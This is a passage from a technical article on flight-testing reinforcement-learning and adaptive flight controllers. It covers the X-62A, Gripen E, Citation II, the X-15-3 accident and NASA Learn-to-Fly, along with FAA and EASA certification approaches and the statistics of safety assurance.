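Two officials described the risk differently. Valpiani said that the jet's safety features allowed the program to take "elevated technical risk", while Gray told The Air Current that every flight test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normally flying an F-16. These statements are consistent if Valpiani meant the risk that an agent would perform badly and Gray meant the risk to the crew. The jet's protections reduce the risk to the crew but don't improve the agent's performance.

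### Later flights of the X-62A

In fall 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers at Lockheed Martin flew new agents in a project called Have Remy, in which the agents had to evade simulated missiles. The engineers trained dozens of agents with domain randomization, the method that Ferede and colleagues used for racing drones, and moved the best ones through increasingly detailed simulators. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six real flights, according to Aerospace America.

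The crew took over at the end of each test, including when an agent exceeded the safety parameters. The participants concluded that the agents had transferred successfully to real flight, but their published account does not give the number of times an agent exceeded the parameters.

One agent surprised the crew when it turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away. The people on board felt negative g and floated out of their seats. A pilot would normally bank left and pull, partly because people tolerate positive g much better. A maneuver like the agent's can stay within a numerical g limit and still be hard for a safety pilot to anticipate. Domain randomization doesn't prevent this, because varying the simulated aircraft doesn't teach an agent what pilots expect.

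The jet flew two more test programs in April 2026. In HAVE HEAT, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to fly toward real airborne targets. They completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). The use of real sensor data was part of what the ACE flights had left untested. The other program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested stronger rules to keep agents within limits that the operator sets, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, which gives no count of trips or violations for either program.

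By July 2026, an agent was also flying a standard F-16 with an added autonomy kit, one of the jets in the VENOM program. According to DARPA (2026), a pilot on board can change between human and AI control with a switch. The announcement does not mention automatic trips. If these jets have fewer automatic protections than the X-62A, their safety will depend more on the agent and on how quickly the pilot reacts. The X-62A's record would then be weaker evidence of their safety.

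### Centaur in a Gripen E

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew a reinforcement-learning agent called Centaur in a Gripen E, its latest fighter. The German company Helsing had trained Centaur in simulation by having it compete against itself. Helsing (2025) says that Centaur gains decades of simulated flying experience in as little as 24 hours. Even 20 years in a day would be about 7,300 times faster than real time.

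Saab made three flights between May 28 and June 3. On the third, Centaur flew against a real Gripen D, an older model (Saab, 2025). The testers varied the starting distance and speed, and cut off data from the command system to see whether the agent could manage without it. A safety pilot could retake control at any time.

The companies planned to analyze the flight data and train the agent further before another series of flights, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025). The X-62A teams also alternated between flying a fixed agent and retraining it on the ground.

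The Gripen flights tested combat beyond visual range, so they provide little evidence about keeping a safe distance in close maneuvers. Helsing does not say whether the safety pilot ever took over or whether Centaur exceeded any limits. Even three flights without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate as high as 63% per flight.

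## A Cessna jet whose controller learned in flight

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology let a controller learn in flight aboard a crewed Cessna Citation II, a twin-engine business jet that the university operates as a research aircraft with the Dutch aerospace center NLR. The agents that flew the Gripen E and the X-62A had finished learning before takeoff. The Citation's controller started each trial with no model of the jet and no training, and had about a minute at most to learn to follow pitch or roll commands.

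Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, report 21 trials from November 2022 and August 2023 and judge 16 of them successful. To their knowledge, these were the first flights of a reinforcement-learning controller that learns in the air on an aircraft in the class covered by CS-25, the European standard for large airplanes. Self-adjusting controllers of other kinds had already flown on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s.

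The controller's task was limited to following a commanded pitch or roll rate. In a pitch trial, it moved the elevator to raise or lower the nose. In a roll trial, it used the ailerons and rudder to roll the jet. Software generated the commands, and the controller did not receive them in advance.

The controller's objective was to minimize only errors in these rates and the size of the control deflections. It set no limits on bank angle, altitude or speed, so nothing in the learning discouraged a steep bank. A roll rate just 0.5 degrees per second too high would bank the jet 30 degrees in a minute. The pilots and the test setup therefore had to keep the aircraft within its limits.

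### How the controller learns

The algorithm, incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP), starts by predicting how the aircraft's motion will change. It uses a local linear model:

x_{t+1} − x_t ≈ F(x_t − x_{t−1}) + G(u_t − u_{t−1}).

Here x is the state, such as pitch rate and angle of attack, and u is the position of the controls, such as the elevator angle. F describes how one change in the state leads to the next, and G describes the effect of a control movement. An airplane's real response is nonlinear, but a linear model is a good approximation over a thousandth of a second. A constant sensor error cancels out because the model uses only differences.

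The software estimates F and G by recursive least squares, which corrects the old estimate after every measurement:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (measured change − predicted change).

The gain is larger when the data so far leave more uncertainty about F and G. A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old measurements so the model can follow changes in the aircraft. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives a factor of 0.99593 for pitch. At 1,000 updates a second, a measurement from one second ago has less than 2% of the weight of a new one.

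The software also estimates the cost-to-go, the total future cost from the current state. For pitch, the cost of one step is

c = Q(pitch rate − commanded rate)² + Ru²,

with nominal weights of Q = 50 and R = 1. The algorithm assumes that the cost-to-go has the quadratic form V(X) = XᵀPX, where X combines the state with the commanded rate and P is a matrix. The software fits P to recent flight data so that V(X_t) is as close as possible to

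c_t + γV(X_{t+1}),

the cost of the current step plus the discounted cost-to-go from the next one. The discount factor γ is 0.4, so a cost five steps ahead counts for only 1%. This makes the controller shortsighted, but it also reduces the harm from errors in the model's predictions.

Finally, the software calculates the control movement Δu with the lowest expected cost. With one control and one error to correct, the formula is

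Δu = −(Ru + γPGz) / (R + γPG²),

where u is the current control position and z is the error the model predicts if the control stays there. The real controller uses the same formula with matrices.

Deep reinforcement learning needs far more parameters and data than the Citation's controller because it stores the policy in a neural network. With pitch rate and angle of attack as the state, the Citation's controller has 12 parameters. Four are in F, two are in G, and six independent ones are in P, because X also includes the commanded rate. Even the tiny network that stabilized the thrown Crazyflie had 276 parameters, and it trained on about 6 minutes of simulated flight. The Citation's controller fitted its model to about 20 seconds of real flight and, in the first successful trial, fitted P to another 20 seconds.

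However, such a simple model is accurate only near the current flight condition. Konatala and colleagues note that a neural network could represent a more complicated cost-to-go but would need more computation and data. Computing time was already limited on the Citation. The flight computer had 1 millisecond for each control step, so it updated P only 20 times a second.

### Moving the controls in order to learn

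A learner can't estimate a control's effect unless the control moves. If the elevator stays still, u_t − u_{t−1} is always zero and any value of G fits the data.

Ordinary feedback control may not provide enough information either, because the control movements then follow the aircraft's motion. Suppose the state is just the pitch rate, the controller always moves the elevator by 0.2 times the latest change in pitch rate, and each change in pitch rate is measured to be 0.8 times the previous one. The values F = 0.9 and G = −0.5 fit these data, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. But F = 0.7 and G = +0.5 fit them equally well, and would mean that the elevator has the opposite effect.

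The solution is to add control movements that don't depend on the aircraft's motion, which engineers call persistent excitation. Each trial began with an open-loop phase, usually 20 to 25 seconds long, in which software moved the controls in a preset pattern. For pitch, the pattern was a "3-2-1-1", in which the elevator alternates between two directions for 3, 2, 1 and 1 units of time. After this phase, the software added a small sine wave to the controller's commands.

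This was exploration in a crewed aircraft, although the engineers had a good idea of what the movements would do because they had used the 3-2-1-1 pattern on the Citation before.

According to Konatala and colleagues, a controller that moves the controls more and discounts old data faster will detect changes in the aircraft sooner, but it will also react more to turbulence and sensor noise.

### Sequential and continuous learning

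The engineers began with a sequential procedure. The first successful pitch trial went as follows:

1. **0 to 20 seconds:** Software moved the elevator in the 3-2-1-1 pattern and estimated F and G, then froze them.
2. **20 to 60 seconds:** The controller followed pitch-rate commands using the frozen model. In the last 5 seconds, the software updated P from the recent data and then froze it too.
3. **60 to 100 seconds:** The controller followed further commands with everything fixed.

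The last 40 seconds were therefore a test of a fixed policy that had finished learning only moments earlier.

After an initial open-loop phase, the software in the continuous procedure kept updating F, G and P while the controller followed its commands. Training and deployment happened at the same time, so there was no finished policy to test before using it.

With either procedure, the software erased after each trial everything it had learned. Like the Crazyflie throws, the 21 trials therefore repeatedly tested a learning method rather than a single policy.

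### The 21 trials

The first ten trials used sequential learning and the other eleven used continuous learning.

| Trials | Procedure | Task | Met the criteria | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 (Nov. 2022) | Sequential | Pitch | 3 of 5 | Trials 2 and 4 failed because the model had the wrong signs |
| 6 | Sequential | Pitch | 1 of 1 | Decent tracking, but large prediction errors |
| 7–8 | Sequential | Roll | 0 of 2 | The jet left level flight before the controller had learned enough |
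| 9 (Aug. 2023) | Sequential | Pitch | 1 of 1 | Oscillations after too short a learning phase |
| 10 | Sequential | Roll | 0 of 1 | The jet left level flight after training |
| 11, 12, 15 | Continuous | Pitch | 3 of 3 | Decent tracking |
| 13, 14, 16–18 | Continuous | Roll | 5 of 5 | Repeatable results |
| 19 | Continuous | Roll, landing gear down | 1 of 1 | Stable learning |
| 20 | Continuous | Roll, flaps at 15° | 1 of 1 | Stable learning |
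| 21 | Continuous | Roll, flaps at 40° | 1 of 1 | Slight oscillations |

The criteria were loose. They set general requirements, such as following the commanded rates and behaving consistently, and the engineers did not test the response against limits on overshoot or steady-state error. Trial 1 passed with an oscillating response and trial 6 passed with large prediction errors, while trial 7 had both problems and failed.

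### How a wrong sign reverses the controls

In trials 2 and 4, the controller gave abnormal elevator commands, and in at least one of those trials the jet entered what Konatala and colleagues call an off-nominal flight condition. The estimates of F and G had not settled after the 3-2-1-1 pattern, and some entries of G had the wrong sign when the software froze the estimates.

A positive elevator angle lowers the nose, so the entry of G that links the elevator to pitch rate should be negative. Suppose its true value is −0.5, so that 1 degree of elevator lowers the pitch rate by 0.5 degrees per second. The pitch rate is 1 degree per second too low, so z = −1. If we ignore the cost of moving the elevator (R = 0), the formula for the command simplifies to

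Δu = −z/G.

With the correct G, Δu is −2 degrees, which raises the pitch rate by 1 degree per second and removes the error. With G = +0.5, Δu is +2 degrees, so the nose drops and the error doubles to −2. The next command is +4 degrees, which doubles the error again. The real controller penalized large deflections, so its errors would grow more slowly, but the elevator would still first move in the wrong direction.

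The wrong model also corrupted P. A valid P is positive definite, which means it assigns every error a positive penalty. In these trials P lost that property, so the controller could penalize some larger errors less than smaller ones.

Konatala and colleagues suspect sensor noise and delays. At 1,000 updates a second, if the pitch rate is changing by 2 degrees per second every second, the model has to detect a change of only 0.002 degrees per second between updates, which noise can easily hide. The angle-of-attack signal also arrived about 100 milliseconds late, compared with 15 milliseconds for the rotation rates. If the elevator reversed every 100 milliseconds, the software could match each movement with the response to the previous one and infer the wrong sign.

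They suggest running the model at a lower rate or penalizing estimates with the wrong sign. The penalty would give the controller some prior knowledge of the aircraft. It would also conflict with an advantage they want to keep, that the controller can work even if a sensor's sign is reversed, because the controller must be free to learn unexpected signs to do this.

### Why roll was harder

The Citation is stable in pitch, but it has a slow instability in roll, called the spiral mode, and gradually rolls away from wings-level flight unless corrected. The open-loop phase allows no correction, so the longer the learner explores, the further the jet may be from level when the controller takes over.

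The 3-2-1-1 pattern made this worse. Holding the ailerons to one side produces a roughly steady roll rate, so the final bank angle depends on the sum of the movements. In this pattern they sum to 3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1, which leaves the jet banked. In trials 7 and 8, the jet left level flight before the controller's parameters had settled.

For trial 10, the engineers replaced the pattern with doublets, which are pairs of equal movements in opposite directions. The jet was still level after the open-loop phase. But they had also shortened the training phase, and the software froze P before it had settled. The jet then turned away from level flight.

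### Did continuous learning solve the problem?

All 11 continuous trials met the criteria, compared with 5 of the 10 sequential ones. The evidence for an improvement is much stronger in roll than in pitch. In roll, all three sequential trials failed and all eight continuous ones succeeded. If the two procedures were equally reliable, the three failures would all fall in the sequential group only about 0.6% of the time. In pitch, sequential learning succeeded in five of seven trials and continuous learning in three of three, a difference that would often occur by chance.

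The engineers also flew all the sequential trials first, so the continuous trials benefited from the engineers' experience and from changes such as the doublets. 11 successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 24%.

An improvement has a plausible explanation, though. A wrong sign in the estimate of G does less harm if it lasts for a moment than if the software freezes it for the rest of the trial. The estimates also varied a lot in the continuous trials, but the controller could still fly the jet.

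Continuous updates can also make a good model worse. In trial 16, the errors in predicting some variables began to grow after 30 seconds. Konatala and colleagues think the likely cause was sharp control movements when the controller took over at 20 seconds.

### Flaps and landing gear

The team wanted a controller that could help a crew recover from damage or a failed component. They changed the jet's aerodynamics with its flaps and landing gear as a safer substitute for real damage or failure.

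In August 2023, the pilots set the flaps or gear and trimmed the jet before switching the controller on. The controller received no information about the change, and its settings stayed the same. It followed roll commands in all four configurations, although it oscillated somewhat with the flaps at 40°. The learned P differed most from the normal one in that configuration, which suggests that the controller had adjusted to it. Because the controller started learning from scratch each time, these trials showed that it could learn to fly a modified jet, but not that it could handle a change made while it was running.

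A third campaign in December 2023 tested that, as Konatala and colleagues report in their verification paper. Of its 15 roll trials, 13 met the criteria, for a total of 29 out of 36 over the three campaigns. In the last six, the pilots changed the configuration while the controller was learning:

| Change during the trial | Met the criteria |
|---|---|
| Landing gear down, then up | 1 of 1 |
| Flaps to 15°, then back to 0° | 3 of 3 |
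| Flaps to 15°, 40°, 15°, then back to 0° | 0 of 2 |

In one of the 15° trials, the flaps extended at about 60 seconds and retracted at about 100 seconds, with no visible effect on how well the jet followed its commands.

The controller also failed two trials with continuous learning, and the verification paper does not explain why. It had passed with the flaps already at 40° in August and again in December, so the setting alone doesn't explain the failures. The changes may have come too fast for the controller to adapt, or the sequence may have taken it through too many different conditions.

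Konatala and colleagues conclude that the controller met their requirement to adapt to different configurations. The results support this for moderate changes. A jammed control surface could alter the aircraft more abruptly than extending the flaps does, and the team has not tested such failures on the jet.

### How the engineers cleared the controller for flight

There is no standard procedure for approving a controller that learns in flight, so the team adapted methods used for conventional controllers. They wrote 15 requirements and tested 11. The four untested requirements covered turbulence and wind, response quality (including overshoot), engine failure, and handling qualities (how an aircraft feels to a pilot).

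The researchers first ran the controller in a detailed simulation of the Citation. At a fixed altitude, it followed commands less accurately at 85 m/s than at 105 m/s, so they made the weight Q depend on dynamic pressure, which rises with airspeed and air density. They also varied Q and the discount factor by 10% and found no abrupt changes in performance.

The researchers searched for dangerous cases with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. It varied properties such as the jet's balance, its inertia and the strength of its controls, mostly by 3% to 10%, to find the combination with the largest tracking error. The researchers then retuned the controller for that worst case.

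The simulator therefore gave the controller indirect prior knowledge. The controller had no model of the jet when it started a trial, but the engineers had used one to choose its weights and forgetting factor, and had run simulations to determine how long it needed to learn.

The worst-case search also did not address the cause of the pitch failures. It varied the aircraft, but a controller that learns its model in flight is designed to handle an unfamiliar aircraft. The likely cause was in the sensors, which the team could not model accurately. They had planned a more realistic simulation using the flight computer but couldn't run it because the aircraft model was not available in the required form.

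Ground tests had a similar limitation. *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft* (Weiser, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team switched on the parked jet's sensors and controls, moved the wind vanes by hand, and checked that the control surfaces responded in the right direction. This can reveal a wiring or software error, but not a wrong sign that the controller learns later in the air.

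The team reduced the remaining risk by flight-testing the algorithm in stages. At first the software only estimated F and G, without controlling the jet. After checking those results on the ground, the engineers added the training of P, and then tested how well the controller followed commands.

### What kept the failures harmless

The main protection did not depend on the learning algorithm working correctly. In 't Veld, Mulder and Looye (2018), in *Flight Tests on fault-tolerant autopilot control laws in laboratory aircraft Citation II*, describe the jet's experimental fly-by-wire system, which lets a research computer move the control surfaces through the autopilot's motors. The normal control columns stay connected, and each motor acts through a friction clutch that slips under enough force, so a pilot can overpower an unwanted command by hand. The pilot can also disconnect the system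 with a switch.

The system is meant for testing new control software, so its approval could not depend on any particular software. The engineers therefore considered the worst that any software could do. In simulations, the largest deviations came from a sudden full command on all three axes at once, with roll and yaw in the same direction and the nose down. Test flights then showed that the crew could recover from simultaneous full commands in every configuration and across the jet's whole range of speeds and altitudes.

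An inverted elevator command is less severe than that, so the pilots could be confident of recovering from it even though no one had proved the learning algorithm safe. The X-62A uses a similar principle, but its safety trips disconnect the agent automatically, whereas recovery on the Citation depended more on the pilots noticing a problem and reacting in time.

Several other arrangements gave them that time:

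- **Altitude:** The trials took place between 2,000 and 3,650 meters. A jet flying at 100 m/s in a 20-degree dive loses 34 meters of height per second, so even from 2,000 meters it would take almost a minute to reach sea level.
- **One axis at a time:** In pitch trials the ailerons and rudder stayed at their trimmed positions, and in roll trials the elevator did.
- **Small movements:** In the trials with published plots, the commanded rates were at most about 2 degrees per second in pitch and 5 in roll. The autopilot's motors also have limited power.
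- **Short trials:** The test cards allowed 110 seconds for a pitch trial and 140 for a roll trial.
- **Live monitoring:** An engineer's laptop compared the model's predictions with the jet's measured motion, so the team could stop a trial if the model got worse.

Weiser and colleagues had no structural model of the jet, so they did not calculate the loads on the airframe beforehand. They considered the resulting risk fairly small because the system had limited control authority, and they watched the airframe and controls for anything unusual.

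After each of the two pitch failures, the team flew another trial on the same day. Konatala and colleagues do not report the largest pitch and bank angles in the failed trials or how the pilots ended those trials, so it is unclear how much safety margin remained.

Many of these protections would be weaker in the emergencies for which the team is developing the controller. During the trials, a pilot could disconnect it and fly an undamaged jet by hand. In a damaged aircraft, the pilot might need the controller because flying by hand is too difficult. The aircraft might also be too low or too unstable for 20 seconds of test movements.

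A controller that can already fly when the emergency begins would have an advantage. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control* (Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, combines a policy trained beforehand with adaptation in flight to control the same type of jet.

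## Why civil aircraft rules favor fixed policies

The Citation's pilots could overpower a controller that had learned the wrong thing. On November 15, 1967, a self-adjusting controller contributed to the breakup of the X-15-3, a NASA rocket plane, and the death of its pilot, Major Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call this the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew.

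### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 flew from dense air to the edge of space. A control movement that barely turns the plane in thin air has a strong effect in dense air, so a controller's gain, or strength of response, has to change during the flight. The pilot selected the gain on two of the three X-15s, while the third, the X-15-3, had a Honeywell MH-96 controller that adjusted its own gains.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), reconstructed how it worked. The MH-96 kept each gain as high as possible without making the plane oscillate. It filtered its own commands to pick out movements at about half a cycle per second, where instability was likely to appear, and calculated

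y = |filtered command| − k_set,

where k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. When y was negative, the gain rose, and when y was positive, it fell. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two planes or higher, especially during re-entry.

The accident is direct evidence about controllers that change in flight. It is only indirect evidence about controllers that learn, because the MH-96 did not use reinforcement learning. It had no reward and kept no record of which actions had worked.

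Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence of events after the plane's launch from a B-52:

1. **After 1 minute:** Electric arcs from the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes.
2. **After about 1.5 minutes:** During a planned wing-rocking maneuver, the plane banked too far and began to drift slowly to the right. Adams had switched his main attitude display to a rarely used mode, and his later control movements suggest that he read it as if it were in the normal mode.
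3. **After almost 4 minutes:** Adams reported a spin. The plane came out of it half a minute later, in an inverted dive.
4. **Seven seconds after the spin ended:** The MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces to their limits at their maximum speed of 26° per second.
5. **Seventeen seconds later:** The plane began to break up.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the start of this sequence to the arcing, not to adaptation. The arcing came from equipment that managers had not required anyone to test under flight conditions. The team thinks the plane would very likely have survived if ground controllers had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. But they conclude that the MH-96's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the plane. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Switching it off would probably have prevented the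 oscillation, but Adams seems to have forgotten to when he changed to manual control.

In the simulation by Dydek and colleagues, the controller plays a larger part. They modeled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two surfaces that controlled pitch and roll. The simulated plane drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. Its adaptive gains also oscillated. Dydek and colleagues conclude that adjusting the gains could not make up for such a large change in the plane.

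However, the 80% figure was their assumption, and the simulated plane never recovered from the spin, although the real one did. The simulation therefore shows how an electrical fault and the MH-96 could together have caused the loss of control, but it can't establish that they did.

Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same simulated fault. One improvement is how it handles control surfaces at their limits. If a controller commands 40° and the surface stops at 30°, the plane responds less than expected, and a simple adaptive controller could keep raising its gain to no effect. The modern one calculates how much of the error comes from the missing 10° and adapts only to the rest. This lets engineers prove stability for a model of the plane with known limits.

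They claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That claim is too strong, because they tested only one kind of fault, and a better controller would not have prevented the arcing or made the display clearer. The accident's influence on engineers is better supported. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same researchers write that "sobering lessons" about the conflict between performance and stability turned their field toward adaptive controllers with stability guarantees.

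### NASA's Learn-to-Fly tests

NASA later tested controllers that start with very little information about their aircraft. Before an aircraft's first flight, engineers normally measure its aerodynamics in a wind tunnel or calculate them. In the Learn-to-Fly project, software estimated them during flight, as Snyder, Bacon and colleagues describe in *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*.

Small preset movements of the control surfaces produced the data. Five times a second, the software chose the terms that best explained the aircraft's motion from a list of candidates (25 for rolling motion) and estimated the size of each. The controller then used the resulting model to set its gains and decide how far to move each surface.

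Like the Citation's controller, this one learned a model of the aircraft, but it did not use rewards to learn which actions to take. Snyder and colleagues consider reinforcement learning a costly approach to flight control because failures do so much damage.

They made 13 flights at a military site in Virginia with two kinds of uncrewed aircraft. The E1 was a model racing airplane that a human pilot flew by radio during takeoff and landing. Woodstock was an unpowered glider of unusual design, which they released from a tethered balloon.

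| Flight | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| E1, 2 and 3 | Software learned while the pilot flew, then the controller took over | Good tracking, with small errors |
| E1, 4 | The same procedure with a simpler controller | Unstable roll oscillation, and the pilot took over |
| E1, 5 and 6 | Learning and control at the same time | No apparent conflict between the two |
| E1, 9 and 11 | Airplane made unstable in pitch | Stabilized, after initial oscillations in flight 11 |
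| E1, 10 | Airplane made roughly neutral in roll | Stabilized after a few oscillations |
| Woodstock, 1 | Balloon launch | Tail hit the balloon's support structure, and the glider spiraled to the ground |
| Woodstock, 2 | Balloon launch | Glider stalled into a spiral and never regained control |

Flight 11 is the best evidence for learning in the air. The human pilot could barely control the destabilized airplane, even with the stick at or near its limits. The software began with a model of a stable airplane, detected the instability within seconds and then flew smoothly.

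The roll oscillation in flight 4 happened while learning was switched off. The controller set its gains using estimates, some of which the software had frozen when the airplane was flying at half the target speed. As the airplane sped up, its control surfaces became more effective, which made the gains too high. One gain was 0.5, compared with 0.06 when the software had frozen its estimates at the target speed. Fixing a controller's parameters therefore doesn't make it safe outside the conditions in which it learned them.

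The second glider had little time to learn. It left the balloon with air meeting its wings at an extreme angle and soon had to turn because the test area was small. A faulty altimeter then triggered a landing mode that raised the nose, which kept the wings stalled. Snyder and colleagues conclude that the approach is feasible but does not yet work on every aircraft.

The difference between the two aircraft also suggests that a fallback is important. The E1's pilot could switch to direct control at any time, and the airplane was already flying normally when learning began.

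### "Learned" and "learning" AI in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a controller that changes in service as a separate problem from one that stays the same. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024, defines two categories:

- **Learned AI** is static in operation. Its developers train it beforehand and assure that particular version before anyone uses it.
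- **Learning AI** keeps changing in operation. Because nobody can qualify every version, the safety case has to cover the learning process itself.

The agents on the X-62A were learned AI in this sense, and the SkyDreamer racing policy would probably count too. The Citation's controller was an example of learning AI.

A manufacturer can train a new version of a learned system on data from service, but each version has to go through safety assurance before it flies. This limits how often the manufacturer can update the system.

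The roadmap treats learning AI as an ongoing research topic rather than banning it, and gives lower priority to methods for assuring it. The FAA thought methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be ready in three to five years with focused work. It expected learning systems to remain in discovery, the earliest stage, for more than three years. Learning systems may also need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification.

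Fixed policies aren't easy to certify either. In conventional software, engineers can trace each part of the design to a requirement, such as "do not exceed 2.5 g". They can't do this for a neural network with thousands of weights, because no single weight corresponds to the g limit. But if the weights are fixed, engineers can at least test and analyze a network that doesn't change.

### The European rules and the industry standard

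The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved toward reinforcement learning in stages. In November 2025, it responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It also covers supervised learning, which trains on examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without such answers. Reinforcement learning is to come later. EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

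In mid-2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, a guidance document that precedes formal rules. The draft adds reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). It also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent during the operation. Comments closed on August 12, 2026, and EASA lists the document as "Proposed Issue 3".

Manufacturers also need an agreed way to show that they meet the rules. The standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States are writing a joint standard for this, known as ED-324 or ARP6983. The responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026. The group plans to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning by June 30, 2027.

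The standard will focus first on offline supervised learning, according to de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*. They illustrate the standard's process with a hypothetical network that finds F-15s and F-16s in a tanker aircraft's camera images. Engineers first define the conditions in which the network must work, including four kinds of lighting. They then require each kind of lighting to make up 25% of every main dataset and keep the test images separate from the training images. Anyone can check these proportions before training begins.

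Reinforcement learning fits this process poorly because the policy's own actions determine what data it receives. A policy that learns early to avoid steep dives will collect little data about them. Engineers also have to assure the simulator and the reward. For example, an error in the fixed-wing interceptor's simulator made turning twice as hard, and checking the proportions in a dataset would not have revealed it.

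Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, at Delft University of Technology, conclude that existing rules offer no adequate way to show that a reinforcement-learning system complies, even if its policy stays fixed in service. Military aircraft have more freedom because EASA's rules don't cover them, which helps explain why the best-known flights of reinforcement-learning agents on large aircraft were in fighters.

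### The argument against learning in service

The case against letting a controller learn during passenger flights has four premises:

1. A learner has to try actions whose results it does not know.
2. On an aircraft with people on board, one bad action can be fatal.
3. After the controller changes, earlier tests no longer describe how the aircraft behaves.
4. Flight testing can't show that a catastrophic failure happens less than about once in a billion flight hours. Guidance for large airplanes in the United States and Europe sets roughly this target for each type of catastrophic failure.

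If all four premises hold and no other evidence can fill the gap, nobody can show that the controller is safe enough to certify. Each premise has some merit, but engineers can weaken all of them.

### Limiting what the learner tries

Exploration is most dangerous when a policy starts with random commands, as the simulated racing policies did. The Citation and Learn-to-Fly controllers instead learned from small preset movements that engineers could check beforehand. Bounded adaptation means limiting the size of these movements and how far the controller can change.

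Smaller test movements make exploration safer but provide less information. If sensor noise stays the same, halving the size of a movement means the software needs about four times as much data for an equally accurate estimate. A 20-second learning phase would then take 80 seconds, which a damaged aircraft might not have.

Good control makes this worse because it suppresses the motion the software learns from. In early simulations of the Woodstock glider, Snyder and colleagues found errors of 30% to 50% in the estimated effects of some control surfaces when learning and control ran together. Changing the list of candidate terms solved the problem, but making the controller less aggressive did not.

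### An independent monitor

A dangerous command need not be fatal if something else can stop it. A run-time monitor, like the safety filters on small drones, can hand control to a simpler backup. Suppose a learner issues a potentially catastrophic command once every 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such command in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is

1/10,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in a billion hours.

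As with the X-62A's safety trips and pilots, the learner's and monitor's failures may not be independent. If 1% of the learner's dangerous commands come from a faulty sensor that also makes the monitor fail, the rate rises to about one in a million hours, or 1,000 times the target. On the second Woodstock flight, for example, a monitor using the same faulty altimeter could also have made the wrong decision.

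The monitor also has to act without waiting for the crew. Adams could have switched off the MH-96, but he was coping with a spin, misleading instruments and a very high workload.

The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research area and asks why, if the backup can guarantee safety, it shouldn't be used all the time. One answer is that the backup may only be able to perform a simple maneuver, such as climbing and circling, while the learner can complete the flight. But on a damaged aircraft, even that maneuver may be impossible without learning how the aircraft now responds, so the monitor would have no safe backup to switch to.

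### Testing a range of controllers

Learning also makes it harder to gather evidence from a fleet. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. If they all use the same fixed policy and have no catastrophic failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of

3 / 3,000,000 = 1 failure per million hours.

If each aircraft learns separately, the fleet contains 1,000 different policies with 3,000 hours each. The bound for each policy is only one failure per 1,000 hours, and even that assumes the policy stayed the same all year.

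Bounded adaptation offers a way around this, because engineers can sometimes prove that every permitted version is stable. In a simple model, a controller corrects an error e once per step, using a gain k that the learner chooses. The effectiveness of the control surface is b, so that

new error = (1 − kb) × e.

Suppose b can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 and the software restricts k to between 0.2 and 1.2. Then kb is between 0.1 and 1.8, and the error shrinks by at least 10% at every step. This holds even if the learner changes k at every step within those limits. Without the upper limit, the learner could set k = 2, and with b = 1.5 the error would reverse direction and double at each step.

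The limits also restrict how well the controller can handle damage. If b fell from 1 to 0.2, a gain of 5 would remove the error in one step, but the highest permitted gain would remove only 24%. If damage reversed the effect of the control, every permitted gain would make the error grow. A real aircraft is harder to analyze because its motions affect one another. Rapid switching between gains can also cause instability, even if each gain is stable on its own.

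### The billion-hour target

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that catastrophic failures occur at most once in a billion hours requires

3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours without such a failure.

The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours. A single catastrophic failure during those hours would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A test program of 3,000 hours without a failure supports a bound of one failure per 1,000 hours, which is a million times too weak.

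Simulators can produce this many hours. Gavin and colleagues simulated a simple drone model at 3,500 times real time, and at that speed about 1,200 desktop computers could simulate 3 billion hours in a month. But those hours would not cover any fault that the simulator leaves out.

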